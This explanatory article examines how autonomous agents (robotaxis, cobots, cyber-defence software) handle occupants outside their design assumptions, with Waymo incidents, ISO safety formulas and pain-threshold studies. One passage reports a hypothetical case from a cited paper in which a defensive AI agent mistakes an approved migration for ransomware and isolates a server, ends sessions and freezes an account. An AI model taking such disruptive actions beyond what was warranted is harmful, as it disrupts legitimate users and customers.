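# Designing AI agents for environments whose occupants differ from training assumptions

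## What an agent assumes about who else will be there

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them with little or no human supervision. Examples include factory robots that plan their own movements, driverless cars, and programs that guard computer networks. Such agents rarely work alone, so their developers must make assumptions about who else will be present and how the others will behave. On 27 December 2024, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, turned right at an intersection in Los Angeles and hit a delivery robot that was trying to get onto the sidewalk. According to AI Incident Database's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), a Waymo spokesperson said the car's software had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object and braked hard, so the two made contact at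 4 miles per hour.

An **occupant** of an agent's environment is a person, animal, machine or software agent that shares the environment and can act in it. The delivery robot was an occupant of the taxi's environment. An empty parked car is only an obstacle, but a driver at the wheel who may pull out is an occupant. An agent's **design envelope** is the set of conditions, including assumptions about occupants, under which its developers built it and tested that it works. Makers of driverless cars write down part of this envelope as an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the driving system is meant to operate. An **envelope violation** is an encounter that falls outside the design envelope, whether or not harm follows.

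Harm often occurs without a violation, and vice versa. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the child had got out of a car in a queue and crossed "at a rapid pace" between two stopped vehicles. This was a harm but hardly a violation, since anyone designing a car for city streets should expect children to do this. The Los Angeles collision did no damage but may well have been a violation, depending on whether Waymo's engineers had tested the car against delivery robots that reverse and set off again. The spokesperson did not make clear whether they had.

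No developer can make the envelope cover everything, and a large fleet runs into the gaps quickly. Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If a single car would meet a situation once in ten years, a fleet of that size would meet it more than once a day. The cars, then in 15 US cities, kept meeting situations that they had "no script to handle" (The Star, 2026, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*).

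### Three forms of assumption

An assumption about occupants can be a list of the kinds expected, a numerical bound on their behaviour, or a pattern that a model has learned from its training data without anyone stating it. All three forms appear in driverless cars, software agents and cobots, which are robots used where people may share the workspace without a fence. The table gives a typical example of each.

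| Form | Cobot | Driverless car | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of kinds | Trained operator, passer-by | Pedestrian, cyclist, car, inanimate object | Administrator, ordinary user, intruder |
| Numerical bound | A person walks up at 1.6 metres per second, a figure from robot safety rules | The car ahead brakes no harder than a set limit | A legitimate user renames no more than a set number of files a minute |
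| Learned pattern | Where a practised worker's hand usually goes next | How human drivers settle who goes first in a narrow street | What requests look like when one user writes at a time |

The form of the assumption determines how anyone could find out that it has failed. A bound is the easiest to check because a sensor measures the speed and the software compares it with the limit. A list is harder because the agent has to recognise that something belongs to none of the listed kinds, using software that has learned only those kinds.

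When an agent learns an assumption from its training data, there is no written statement to compare with the environment. Developers trained driverless cars to cope with erratic human drivers, as Herger (2026) observes in *First Robotaxi Triell*, and the cars now meet other companies' driverless taxis, which are erratic in a different way. Probably no engineer wrote down that the other drivers would be human; it was just true of the roads where the companies gathered their data. With large language models, an agent's developer may be unable to look for such patterns at all, because the company that trained the underlying model often does not disclose the training data.

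### Four kinds of mismatch

A design may leave out a kind of occupant altogether, and the software then has to treat that occupant as something else. The sidewalk robot is probably an example. "Inanimate object" was a true description of it, but would also describe a mailbox. The label matters because, according to the Waymo spokesperson, the car's behaviour depends on how it classifies what is around it, with more caution near children and pedestrians. A small machine that moves off by itself (this one was under a remote human supervisor at the time) fits badly into a scheme in which living things move and objects mostly do not.

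More often, the occupant is of a familiar kind but behaves in an unfamiliar way. At a chess tournament in Moscow in July 2022, a robot arm took a piece from its seven-year-old opponent, then gripped and broke the boy's finger as he tried to make his move. The president of the Moscow Chess Federation said in AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022) that the robot had appeared at many earlier events without incident. The federation's vice-president blamed the boy for moving too quickly. "There are certain safety rules," he said, as Michigan Public (2022) reported, "and the child, apparently, violated them." If he was right about the cause, the design protected children only if they waited their turn, and the clean record is mainly evidence that earlier opponents had waited. However, the officials spoke for the body that had rented the robot, and they did not give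 an engineer's account of the fault.

In other cases the agent recognises the occupant and predicts its movements, but gives it the wrong role or authority. A school bus, for example, is a large vehicle that can also order other traffic to stop. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the US road safety regulator. Police officers directing traffic by hand pose the same problem. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), one of the November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. An officer's order still applies when a truck passes in front of the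 officer, but software that ties authority to what the cameras currently show may act as though the order had lapsed. The agent can also make the opposite error and grant someone too much authority. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer.

Software agents also have to tell their principals, the people or organisations whose instructions they are meant to follow, apart from everyone else who can reach them. *SecODD* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, describes a hypothetical case in which a defensive agent sees that files are being renamed in bulk on an important server and takes this for ransomware. It cuts the server off from the network, ends users' sessions and freezes an account, which disrupts a service that customers use. The agent mistakes authorised staff carrying out an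 approved data migration for attackers, because nobody had entered the migration window into its stated operating conditions.

Lastly, familiar occupants may appear in unfamiliar numbers or combinations. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, describes a video of 23 Waymo cars lined up behind one van on a San Francisco street. The van had apparently stopped in its lane, and a double solid line kept the cars from passing. Waiting behind a van is sensible for one car, but 23 cars following the same rule create a blockage that testing cars one at a time would not have revealed.

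凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a standoff in Austin, Texas, in October 2026. A Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a car from Amazon's Zoox met in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab reversed to make room, came forward and reversed again without breaking the deadlock. The problem was the mix of cars, since each acted on its own sensors and had no means of negotiating with the other makes. Human drivers would have settled it with a glance or a wave. The story rests on bystanders' videos, which show that the cars were stuck but only suggest why.

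The four kinds overlap. California's highway patrol sometimes slows a whole freeway with a "rolling roadblock", in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves across all the lanes. In November 2026 a Waymo tried to get past one. Any designer would expect police cars on the road, but this one was driving unusually, and its weaving was an order to stay behind. An engineer who corrected only the Waymo's prediction of the patrol car's path would still need to make it treat the weaving as an order.

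### What a learned model does with an unfamiliar input

An input is **out-of-distribution** when it is unlike the data a system was trained on. Ordinary software often stops with an error when it receives input its programmers did not plan for, but a learned model generally still returns an answer of the usual type, and often a confident one.

The arithmetic of a common sort of classifier shows why. Suppose a model knows three kinds of road user: pedestrian, cyclist and car. For each image it computes three scores, *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, and converts them into probabilities with the formula

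*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)).

The three probabilities always add up to 1, so the model cannot output "none of these". If the image shows a delivery robot and the scores are 4, 1 and 0 (invented figures), the probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%, and the model labels the robot a pedestrian with 94% confidence. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same probabilities, because the formula keeps only the differences between scores. Even if low scores for every label indicated that the image fitted none of them well, the probabilities would not show it. The 94% means only that "pedestrian" fits better than the other two labels.

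Language models fail in a similar way, but with sentences instead of percentages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, call these failures silent because the model produces fluent wrong output when it should abstain. They also point out that "unlike the training data" is ambiguous for these models because they are trained in several stages on different data. They define an input *x* as out-of-distribution for stage *k* if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability *p*ₖ(*x*) falls below a threshold *τ*ₖ. A coding instruction in an unusual format may resemble much of the text from which the model first learned language, but nothing in the later stage that taught it to follow instructions. The model then has the knowledge it needs but still fails to follow the instruction,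 and more knowledge would not help.

An input can be out-of-distribution and still fall within the conditions a system was designed to handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) separates three cases, using the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training images may contain too few examples for the model to learn from. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers tuned the training, and more data of the same sort may not fix that. The same distinctions apply to occupants. A rider on a recumbent bicycle is a cyclist, so a car approved for streets with cyclists should be able to handle that rider, even if such riders rarely appear in its training data.

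The reverse case, in which the input is ordinary but the agent is wrong about who is behind it, is harder to handle. In the migration example, the renamed files may look just as they would in a real attack, so comparing them with training data would not expose the mistake. To catch it, the agent needs access to a schedule of approved changes.

A **runtime monitor** is a component that checks whether an agent's assumptions still hold while the agent is operating. To be checked, those assumptions must be stated as specific conditions. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) proposes defining an operating domain by the conditions for entering it, those that must hold throughout, and those for leaving it, each with a required level of confidence. One entry condition in its highway example is that the vehicle does not plan to leave the highway within the next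 60 seconds, which a car can check against its own route. A condition such as "no pedestrians on the carriageway" is harder to check because the monitor has to rely on a pedestrian detector. If the driving system uses the same detector, a single missed pedestrian can cause both the driving system and the monitor to fail.

A monitor can also raise a false alarm, warning when no assumption has been broken. Even a correct warning helps only if the agent responds with a fallback, such as stopping or asking a human. For its own example, *SecODD* recommends that when information about approved changes is missing, the defensive agent should drop to a lower level of authority and require two independent signs of ransomware before isolating anything.

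### What different kinds of evidence can show

Written safety rules and operating limits are the best evidence of what designers assumed, because they state the expected occupants and bounds explicitly. They don't show what patterns a model picked up in training or how often actual conditions differ from the written ones. Theorists can derive what follows if an agent's set of models leaves out the true occupant, but their conclusions depend on their premises. In controlled experiments, researchers can isolate a cause by changing only the partner and measuring the difference, but the setting is simplified and the researchers choose the partner. Live trials include occupants nobody chose, but they are usually short and have staff at hand.

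Accident and fleet records show what happened, but rarely why. A February 2026 crash report to NHTSA describes a Waymo car in San Francisco that moved off at a green light, stopped again for a pedestrian and was in a collision with a passenger car. The published narrative, which leaves the exact date and street names blank, gives the order of events but does not establish whether the human driver had expected the Waymo to keep going. Records also depend on someone noticing a problem, so an agent that misjudges an occupant without consequences usually leaves no report. Tests of runtime monitors are narrower in scope. They measure how many staged violations a detector catches and how many false alarms it raises, and the figures cover only the violations the testers thought to stage.

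## What robot safety rules assume about nearby people

A fence protects people from an industrial robot almost regardless of how they behave. A collaborative robot, or cobot, has no fence, so whoever installs it has to work out who will come near and how fast. The main rules for this come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which recognises four ways of running a robot beside people. In one, the robot stands still while someone is in its space. In another, it moves only when a worker guides it by hand. The other two, speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting, let the robot keep working by itself near people. These two depend on figures for how fast people move and what causes them pain, which describe a particular sort of person.

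### Speed and separation monitoring

**Speed and separation monitoring** slows or stops a robot according to its distance from a person. A laser scanner, camera or pressure-sensitive floor measures that distance repeatedly. The robot's controller brakes the robot when the distance falls below the **protective separation distance**, the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before the person reaches it. The robot can start again once the person has moved away.

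ISO's formula for this distance adds up everything that can eat into the gap before the robot is at rest:

*Sp* = *Sh* + *Sr* + *Ss* + *C* + *Zd* + *Zr*.

The table defines the terms and gives an example in which the robot moves at 1 metre per second (m/s), takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate for 0.3 seconds. A hand can reach 0.2 m into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and the two position errors total 0.1 m.

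| Term | What it allows for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Sh* | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m |
| *Sr* | The robot's movement during its reaction time | 0.10 m |
| *Ss* | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| *C* | Intrusion distance: how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before detection | 0.20 m |
| *Zd* + *Zr* | Errors in the measured positions of the person (*Zd*) and the robot (*Zr*) | 0.10 m |
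| *Sp* | Protective separation distance | 1.19 m |

The default value of the person's share is *Sh* = 1.6 × (*Tr* + *Ts*), where *Tr* is the reaction time, *Ts* is the stopping time (not the distance *Ss*), and 1.6 m/s is an assumed walking speed. The speed multiplies the sum of the two times because the person keeps walking during both periods. One online text of *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* by Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) omits the brackets, and a reader who used that version would allow 0.46 m instead of 0.64 m.

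Suppose someone runs at the robot at 4 m/s. In 0.16 seconds the runner covers the 0.64 m allowed for human movement, but the robot needs 0.4 seconds to stop. In that time the runner could cover 1.6 m, more than the whole protective distance. If the sensor happens to detect the runner at once and measure every position exactly, the 0.3 m set aside for intrusion and error can cover some of the extra human movement. The robot would then stop in time for anyone approaching at up to about 2.35 m/s. The 4 m/s runner would still meet the arm after about a quarter of a second, with the arm moving at roughly half its original speed. To allow for this runner, the installer would need a protective distance of 2.15 m.

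ISO also lets installers use a person's actual speed in place of the fixed figure. The general form is

*Sh* = ∫ *vh*(*t*) d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₀ + *Tr* + *Ts*,

where *vh*(*t*) is the person's speed towards the robot at time *t*, and *t*₀ is the present. The difficulty is that the integral runs over the next few tenths of a second, while a sensor can only measure speed up to now. Someone who is standing still may lunge. An installer who shortens the distance on the strength of a measured speed therefore needs a further assumption, about how quickly people can speed up.

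In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) calculated the separation distance for a KUKA LBR iiwa robot arm that moved at up to 1 m/s in their set-up. The arm took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. The total was 1.17 m, made up of 0.85 m for the person's movement, 0.10 m for the robot's reaction and 0.22 m for its braking. Nearly three-quarters of the distance therefore came from the assumed walking speed. The team set the intrusion distance to zero, because nobody could enter the workspace undetected, and added allowances for the size of body parts afterwards. Their camera system tracked only the upper body and hips, on the assumption of "standard behavior of the operator", so the design did not cover someone who put a foot up on the table.

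*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) assumes that a person moves at 1.6 m/s when more than half a metre from the robot and at 2.0 m/s when closer. The higher figure makes sense within arm's reach, since people can move their hands faster than they walk.

### Who falls outside the rules

The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, a general standard on how far to place safeguards from dangerous machinery. The scope of the current edition describes its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience" (ISO, 2024). It excludes running, jumping and falling, and states that other types of approach can be faster or slower than the listed speeds.

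Leaving out falls is a significant gap because a ban on running on the factory floor does not stop workers from tripping. A body that drops freely through half a metre reaches about 3 m/s, nearly twice the assumed walking speed. A worker who stumbles towards a cobot may therefore reach it before it has stopped, even if the worker has followed every instruction and the robot has worked as designed.

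The same standard applies only to safeguards for people aged 14 and over. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers an even narrower group. Its part for robot manufacturers excludes hazards that arise where "the public, all ages or non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025). Its part for integrators, the firms that build robots into workplaces, has a similar exclusion and also excludes service robots and consumer products (ISO, 2025). The Moscow chess match, in which a seven-year-old played a robot arm at a public event, would fall outside these rules because of both the child's age and the setting.

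These limits are reasonable for a factory, because an employer decides who comes in and can train them. But the same model of robot arm can also pour coffee in a shop or perform at a trade fair, and it may still come with its certificate of compliance. A shopkeeper who sees that a robot complies with ISO 10218 might easily assume it is safe around customers' children.

Integrators must look beyond the default numbers and consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which surely includes people hurrying across a workshop. An integrator who took this seriously would assume people move faster than 1.6 m/s or put up a barrier. Either measure would take up floor space or production time, though, and the formula, which is correct for someone walking, includes no warning that the result would change for someone running.

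### What changed in the 2025 edition

Until 2025, most of the detail on robots working beside people was in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which ISO issued in 2016. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared it line by line with the old and new editions of ISO 10218. The 2025 edition absorbed most of the specification's requirements. The formulas for the protective separation distance are now in Annex L of the part for integrators. That annex is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it. The limits on contact force and pressure are in Annex M, which is only informative, but the main text refers to them, and integrators who rely on them must now measure the forces and pressures their robots exert.

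ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot" because, as Hartmann and colleagues explain, collaboration is a property of the application, not the machine. A lightweight arm with rounded edges may be harmless when it hands over sponges but dangerous when it holds a knife. By the same logic, assumptions about occupants are specific to each installation, so an integrator who moves an arm to a new site has to make new ones.

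Some of those assumptions must now appear in writing. The instruction handbook for an application that uses separation monitoring must state the number of people planned for and the stopping distances. A supervisor who sees three people around the machine can then check the handbook and find that the integrator planned for one. Previously, only the engineer who configured the sensors might have known that.

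### Power and force limiting

With **power and force limiting**, a moving robot may touch people as long as the contact is gentle enough. The rules distinguish *transient* contact, in which the robot strikes a body part that is free to recoil, from *quasi-static* contact, in which it clamps the body part against a table, a wall or another part of the robot. Clamping is worse because the person cannot move away. For both, ISO/TS 15066 set the limit at the onset of pain and ruled out even slight injuries.

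To turn a pain limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body as a spring of stiffness *k*. If a robot of effective mass *m*ᵣ meets a body part of effective mass *m*ₕ at relative speed *v*, the energy of the collision is ½*μv*², where the "reduced mass" *μ* satisfies 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ. Compressing the spring until it pushes back with force *F* takes an energy of *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two energies equal gives *v* = *F*/√(*μk*). The largest permitted force is the pressure limit *p* multiplied by the contact area *A*, so the speed limit is

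*v*ₘₐₓ = *pA* / √(*μk*).

Svarny and colleagues calculated the speed limit for a robot arm striking a person's chest. They used a pressure limit of 2.4 million pascals and a contact area of 1 square centimetre, which together allow a force of 240 newtons. With a mass of 40 kg for the person, about 12 kg for the robot (half its total mass, a simplification in the rules) and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the speed limit comes to 0.50 m/s. They ran the arm at 0.42 m/s to leave a safety margin.

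The *v* in this formula is the relative speed, so the person's own movement counts. Someone who walks into a motionless arm at 1.6 m/s reaches three times the calculated limit. According to Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, most methods of this type, including their own, assume that people do not actively move into a hurtful contact, which means the closing speed would never exceed the robot's speed. When a cobot switches between the two methods, the assumption about people therefore changes. While the cobot keeps its distance, the rules allow for someone walking straight at it, but once it is slow enough to touch someone, the rules assume that person adds no speed to the collision.

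Thumm and colleagues also object to two shortcuts in the rules. The first uses half the robot's total mass as the effective mass in a collision. Earlier experiments had shown that this is wrong, because the effective mass depends on the arm's position and the direction of impact. The second treats any contact as safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 m/s. This fails for heavy robots, and even a light robot can injure someone at this speed if it has a sharp tool.

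### Whose pain the limits describe

The pressure limits can be traced to a University of Mainz project that measured sensitivity to pain to help set them, as Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) reported in *Kollaborierende Roboter*. The project aimed to find pain thresholds at 29 sites on the body, according to *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a project summary from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. DGUV confirms that the results were used in developing ISO/TS 15066.

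The Mainz study had 100 subjects, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022). The team pressed a metal block, 14 mm square with rounded edges, against each site until the subject felt the pressure turn into slight pain. Catalogue keywords for the resulting article, *Pressure pain thresholds* (Geissler, Letzel and colleagues), list healthy volunteers of both sexes in age groups from "adolescent" to "aged". In medical catalogues, "adolescent" includes 18-year-olds, so the keyword does not show that the team tested children.

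Because the team pressed slowly with one fairly sharp shape, the pressure limits apply only to clamping by a similar object. The limits for impacts and blunt contacts were estimated from earlier literature, and Behrens and colleagues call them preliminary and experimentally unverified. Impact data are scarce. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a clinical trial of impacts on two parts of the body, notes that most earlier studies looked only at pinching or clamping.

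Behrens and colleagues measured pain thresholds in 112 subjects at 28 sites on the body. They used a slow press for clamping and a swinging pendulum for impacts, and raised the load step by step until the subject reported slight pain. Their doctors excluded the muscle at the side of the neck from testing because a blow there might damage nerves that control essential functions. At some sites, men and women had different pain thresholds. A limit that suits the average worker in a mostly male factory may therefore be too high for many of the women there. The team proposed calculating limits for the actual mix of people at a workplace.

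Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested a much narrower group of 40 healthy men aged 20 to 29. They excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, heart disease or disorders of the muscles and joints, and anyone who was or might become pregnant. They tested the men when they were well fed and rested, and strongly recommended at least six hours' sleep the night before. These are sensible precautions in a pain experiment, but the study could not have included a tired 58-year-old man with diabetes, who is an ordinary factory worker within the scope of ISO 10218.

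Data on children are missing, and the formula also permits a higher speed for them because a lighter body gives way more easily. If the 40 kg in the chest calculation becomes 20 kg and everything else stays the same, the limit rises from 0.50 to about 0.55 m/s. Only lower pressure limits could offset this, and the studies of adults cannot provide them. Children are also shorter, so an arm that would touch an adult's chest may be level with a child's face. Following ISO's figures, Thumm and colleagues allow 0.11 joules of contact energy for the face and 1.6 joules for the chest.

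Pain limits may protect frail people less well. A pain limit prevents injuries only if pain starts at a much lower force than injury. Behrens and colleagues confirmed that it does in initial tests on arms and legs, but they tested only people fit enough to take part. Someone with brittle bones or very thin skin might be injured at a lower force, and someone with nerve damage might feel pain only at a higher one. Either change would narrow the gap between pain and injury, and in the worst case injury would come first.

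Frail people and small children are most likely to meet robots in homes, shops and care homes, where ISO 10218 does not apply. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things or help people walk. A manufacturer bringing a factory arm into a care home therefore needs a new safety case.

Humanoids do not fit well into the factory rules either. Separation monitoring depends on the robot stopping, which is safe for an arm on a fixed base. But a two-legged robot needs power to balance, so if it cuts power when someone comes near, it may fall on them. ISO 10218 also excludes hazards from mobility when an arm is part of a mobile platform. An integrator could therefore apply the contact limits to a humanoid's arms and still find no guidance in this standard on how it should walk among people.

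### Treating machines differently from people

Standard separation monitoring does not ask what has come near the robot. A driverless cart delivering parts makes the arm slow down just as a worker would. Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed to avoid this by adding a factor *T* to the formula:

*Sp* = *Sh* × *T* + *Sr* + *Ss* + *C* + *Zd* + *Zr*.

The new factor, *T*, is 1 for a person and 0 for a machine, so the allowance for human movement disappears when a cart drives past. For a robot moving at 2.5 m/s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the proposal gives a protective distance of 2.92 m. It says that setting *T* to 0 reduces this by about 2 m, but its figures imply a total reaction and stopping time of one second, which makes the reduction 1.6 m. That leaves about 1.3 m for a cart, still less than half the original distance. This shorter distance doesn't allow for the cart's own movement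 towards the robot, which the proposal accepts because a collision between machines costs only money.

The team used small thermal cameras to tell people from carts. The controller would set *T* to 1 if any pixel showed more than 24 °C. They took 100 readings of one man at each of eight distances from 0.5 to 4 m, in a room at about 22 °C. A camera with a 33° view registered him clearly at every distance, but one with a 90° view could not distinguish him from the empty room when he was more than 2 m away. At that range, each pixel covered so much background that his warmth was averaged away.

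With the wide camera, the robot would classify a man walking towards it as a machine until he was 2 m away, so it would start braking for him almost a metre too late. This is a calculation, as the team tested only the cameras. Clothing could cause the same error. Helmets, masks and goggles hide body heat, and the narrow camera gave lower readings at close range, when the man's head was out of view and his long sleeves covered his arms.

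The paper also suggests that *T* could be a probability instead of a yes or no. This can be worse, even though it looks more careful. If the software assigns equal probability to a person and a cart, it would allow 0.8 m for human movement, which is too little for a person and unnecessary for a cart. Since mistaking a person for a cart is much worse than the reverse, a safer rule would keep *T* at 1 until the probability of a person being there was close to zero.

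Bricher and Müller used a depth camera and four kinds of image-recognition software to detect people or individual body parts, and slowed the robot only when one came too close. When the task was tightening screws on an engine block, the best version cut the time per cycle by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner. The trial had one human subject and ten runs per method, and Bricher and Müller present it as a feasibility study rather than a system ready for use. Software that drew a box round each person failed to detect anyone in certain poses, and software that located the joints had trouble when something partly hid the body.

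A laser scanner that treats every intruder as a person wastes a few seconds on each cart, but it only has to sense that something is there. It needs no list of occupants and works just as well for a child, a wheelchair user or a dog that is large enough to detect. A robot whose behaviour depends on how its software classifies an intruder can work faster, but it is safe only for people whom the software recognises as people. If the software classifies a person as a cart, the robot keeps moving at a speed that nobody has checked for human contact.

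### Bounding every position a person could reach

Another way to recover lost time is to keep assuming that every intruder is a person but work out more precisely where that person could be. Some systems predict the most likely movement, which can go wrong when people move unexpectedly. Thumm and colleagues instead calculate a **reachable set**, which contains every position any part of the body could occupy within a given time.

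Their controller runs 167 cycles a second on the real robot. In each cycle, it plans one small step of the intended movement, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. It then calculates all the space the robot could sweep through during this plan and all the space the person could reach in the same time. If the two do not overlap, the robot takes the step. If they do, the controller checks whether the contact could clamp the person or only knock a body part aside, and whether the robot's energy would be below the limit for that contact. If the check fails, the robot carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed in the previous cycle. Because it always has such a manoeuvre ready, a robot that starts from a safe standstill stays safe if the assumptions hold.

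Both reachable-set methods let the robot do much more work than a fixed stopping distance did. The team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and assembling parts, beside a stopped robot, then simulated how much of its own work the robot would have completed under different rules. With a fixed rule that stopped it whenever anyone was within 1.17 m of its base, the robot completed 7% of the movement it would have made with no safety system. Using reachable sets to rule out all contact with the moving robot raised this to 59%, and the full method, which permits gentle contact, raised it to 93%. In a test with a real robot, the two reachable-set methods reached 56% and 94%.

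The paper lists "arbitrary human motion" among the things the method can handle. The motion can be in any direction, but the reachable sets assume that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s. Over 0.4 seconds, each set grows by 0.64 m in every direction, the same allowance as in the worked example above. The 4 m/s runner would be outside the set almost at once, having moved 40 cm in the first tenth of a second while the set grew by 16 cm. Measuring the runner's position again in every cycle helps the controller detect this sooner, but the robot still needs time to brake.

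Even someone who isn't running can break this assumption. A hand moving at 2.0 m/s, the speed that Bricher and Müller allow for at close range, exceeds the assumed speed, and people working with their hands next to a robot arm may move that fast whenever they grab something that is about to fall.

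## How driverless cars' operating limits describe other road users

A driverless-car company can't keep children and untrained people off a public street the way an employer can keep them away from a robot arm, but it can choose which streets its cars use, and at what speeds and in what weather they drive. It records these choices in the operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) quotes it as the conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on place, weather and time of day, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics".

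This definition covers other road users only through the word "traffic". Standardland's *ODD*, a reference page on the term, gives two examples. One is a system for access-controlled freeways in slow traffic, fair weather and good road conditions. Since such freeways mostly keep out pedestrians and cyclists, this ODD indirectly limits who else is on the road. The other is a vehicle that drives only in a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. This example does not mention who else might be there.

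### Where road users enter the description

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, provides a vocabulary for writing ODDs. It divides operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions (weather, lighting and connectivity) and dynamic elements (things that move). Dynamic elements include the car itself and "traffic agents", meaning anyone who uses the road, the sidewalk or the space beside them. The standard has about eight pages on scenery, four on environmental conditions and two on dynamic elements.

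A sample ODD for an imaginary taxi service, written under ISO's headings, shows the difference in precision.

| Part of the ODD | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped local roads in one district, no more than two lanes each way, no roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Rain below 2.5 mm an hour, no snow, street lighting after dark |
| Dynamic elements: the car | Up to 50 km/h in the dry and 30 km/h in rain |
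| Dynamic elements: traffic agents | Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians |

A rain gauge can show whether rain is below a limit of 2.5 mm an hour, but the entry "pedestrians" is less precise. It covers an adult waiting at a crossing, a child chasing a ball and someone carrying a disco ball, an example from Ed Olson, head of the driverless-car company May Mobility (Tech Brew, 2026). ISO allows developers to add finer categories, but the entry is broad because a narrower one, such as "adult pedestrians only", would rule out almost every street, since the company cannot keep children away.

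Two of ISO's rules broaden the operational design domain (ODD) further. If a developer includes a general category, the ODD covers all the standard's subcategories of it, and if a developer includes a zone, the ODD covers everything inside it that isn't explicitly excluded. If Waymo defined its Los Angeles ODD by a boundary on a map and followed this rule, the delivery robot that its car hit in December 2024 was inside the ODD by default, though it could still have been outside the design envelope.

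The ODD also leaves out most of what road users do. ISO puts their behaviour in test scenarios, which developers write separately. In April 2026, WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, wanted a sentence corrected in guidance for new United Nations rules. Its reason was that an ODD doesn't define traffic behaviour, according to *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

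A car handles other road users' behaviour through **object and event detection and response** (OEDR), which means noticing what is happening around it, deciding what to do and doing it. The car performs this task inside its ODD. The patrol car that weaved across a Californian freeway, for example, was an ordinary vehicle on an ordinary road, so a program that compared the scene with an ODD like the sample above would have found nothing outside the limits.

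### Making the assumptions explicit

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, covers some of this missing behaviour by requiring developers to consider a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users move. An overview by IEEE (2022) divides these users into pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users and vehicles. For each of several common driving situations, the developer works out which movements could bring each kind of road user closer to the car, and puts a bound on them. For instance, the developer needs a bound on how hard a vehicle might brake when the car is following it, and bounds on a person's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time when the car is driving alongside them.

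The bounds should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the IEEE standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard generally lets developers choose the numbers. Regulators had set very few by early 2022. One was a German rule that lets designers assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared.

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to measure the numbers from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The video showed 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the driverless one, found the situations that IEEE describes and recorded the most extreme movement in each.

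In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the leading vehicle never braked harder than about 2.0 m/s², a fifth of the German figure. Suppose a driverless car follows at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs a gap of about 17 m if the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s², but less than half a metre if that vehicle never exceeds 2.0 m/s². Using the 2.0 m/s² figure as a safety bound would make the car dangerous, because the figure comes from three hours in Aachen in which nobody had to make an emergency stop.

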